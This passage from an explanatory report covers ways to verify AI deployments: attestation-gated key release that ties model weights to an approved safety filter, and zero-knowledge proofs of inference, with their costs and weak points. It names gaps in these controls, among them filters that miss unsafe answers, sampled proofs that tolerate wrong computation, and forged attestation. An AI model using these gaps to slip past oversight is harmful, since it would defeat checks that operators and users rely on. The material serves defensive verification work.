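Bicakci stresses that attestation cannot show that the rules are fair or the model unbiased. Bicakci also sees a conflict of interest if the agency maintains its own list of approved hashes, and prefers that an independent body maintain it. The proposal has no prototype or measurements, so its speed and cost are unknown.

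### What a key broker can require

A key-release policy can use the same kinds of evidence. Suppose a developer's model license requires every operator to keep a filter running. The developer approves only a server image that passes all answers through the filter, and the broker releases the key only to servers whose measurement matches that image. An operator who removes the filter can't get the key to decrypt the weights. Similarly, a hospital could release the key to its patient records only to a server whose weight hash matches an audited model.

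When the server starts, the broker decides whether to release the key, before the model has answered any questions. Suppose the model then answers a million questions and 1,000 of its answers are unsafe. A filter that catches 54% of the unsafe answers lets 460 through. The broker's records would show only that it released the key once, to a server that met every condition.

The policy also has to stop approving old versions of the filter once researchers find a way around them. In Jin and colleagues' design, a policy that approves the wrapper also approves every agent that a developer might later put inside it.

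Checks after the key release can limit the damage. The user's software can refuse any answer that lacks a valid report, and a timer like Google's lets the model owner stop the server if the filter turns out to be weak.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a computation was correct while keeping chosen inputs, such as a model's weights, secret. Allen and colleagues describe the usual pattern, in which the provider publishes a commitment to its weights, a short value that it cannot later match to different weights. With each answer, the provider sends a proof that the committed model produced that answer from the given input. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting a chip maker, so a stolen attestation key does not help an attacker forge one.

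Checking a computation can take much less work than repeating it. Suppose a server is given the matrices A, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B, with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and returns C, with rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), as their product. The checker picks a random vector, say v = (1, 3), and compares A(Bv) with Cv.

- Bv = (23, 31), so A(Bv) = (85, 193).
- Cv = (85, 193), which matches.

If the server had claimed 51 instead of 50, Cv would end in 196 and the check would fail. Multiplying two 5,000-by-5,000 matrices by the standard method takes 125 billion multiplications, while the check takes 75 million. Proofs of AI inference extend this idea to the whole model and don't require the checker to have the weights.

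Producing the proof takes the most computation, but the amount required has fallen quickly. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, a system from 2024, on a model with 7 billion parameters. In November 2026, two new systems handled much larger models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which the company built with academic and industry collaborators. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) presented a system that proves complete replies, including how the model sampled each token. The figures for FlashProve come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

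| Method | Model | Time to produce | Time to check | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation (Proof-of-Guardrail) | GPT-5.1, through an outside service | 0.1 s | 0.005 s | Kilobytes |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 s for one inference | 2.4 s | 183 KB |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 19 s | 135 MiB |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | About 110 tokens per second | 17 s | 19 MB |

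Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove an answer as to compute it, and costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. FlashProve needs about 72 times the GPU time of ordinary serving software, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested. For comparison, Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the model that FlashProve uses.

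In April 2026, Bicakci judged these proofs too expensive for grant evaluation with models of tens of billions of parameters. Sable has since weakened that argument. It proves a 16,384-token sequence in 398 seconds. At the same GPU price, that costs about 28 cents, or $2,800 for 10,000 proposals. But the person checking a Sable proof needs the prompt, which would contain the agency's secret scoring rules. Sable's proofs are also not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights. FlashProve hides the weights but handles at most 1,024 tokens.

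Both systems also prove a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, while ordinary servers use floating-point numbers and round slightly differently. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched FlashProve's integer model at every token. A provider would have to serve the integer version or accept a looser check. Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B has 8.3% higher perplexity than the original, which means it predicts text somewhat less well.

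*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) instead proves a random sample of the calculations that an ordinary server performed. With the default settings, a provider could get just under half of the computation wrong in every answer and still pass. Lowering that share to a tenth would raise the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and require about 6.6 times as much proving work. The sampling method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* is much faster, and its check takes 12 milliseconds. Allen and colleagues note that such methods can detect a provider that runs a different model, but do not yet fully protect against one that fabricates the record of its computation.

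A zero-knowledge proof could support the first three claims without trusted hardware. It could show that a particular filter model classified the answer as "safe", though that classification could still be wrong.

A zero-knowledge proof can't replace attestation in key release, because the broker has to decide whether to release the key before the computation starts, and the proof exists only afterwards. The server that produces the proof also has to read the weights and prompts, and the proof does not stop the server's operator from copying them. A service could use both methods, with attestation controlling the key and a zero-knowledge proof accompanying selected answers. If an attacker forged the attestation report, users could still verify which model had produced those answers, but the attacker would have the key to the weights.
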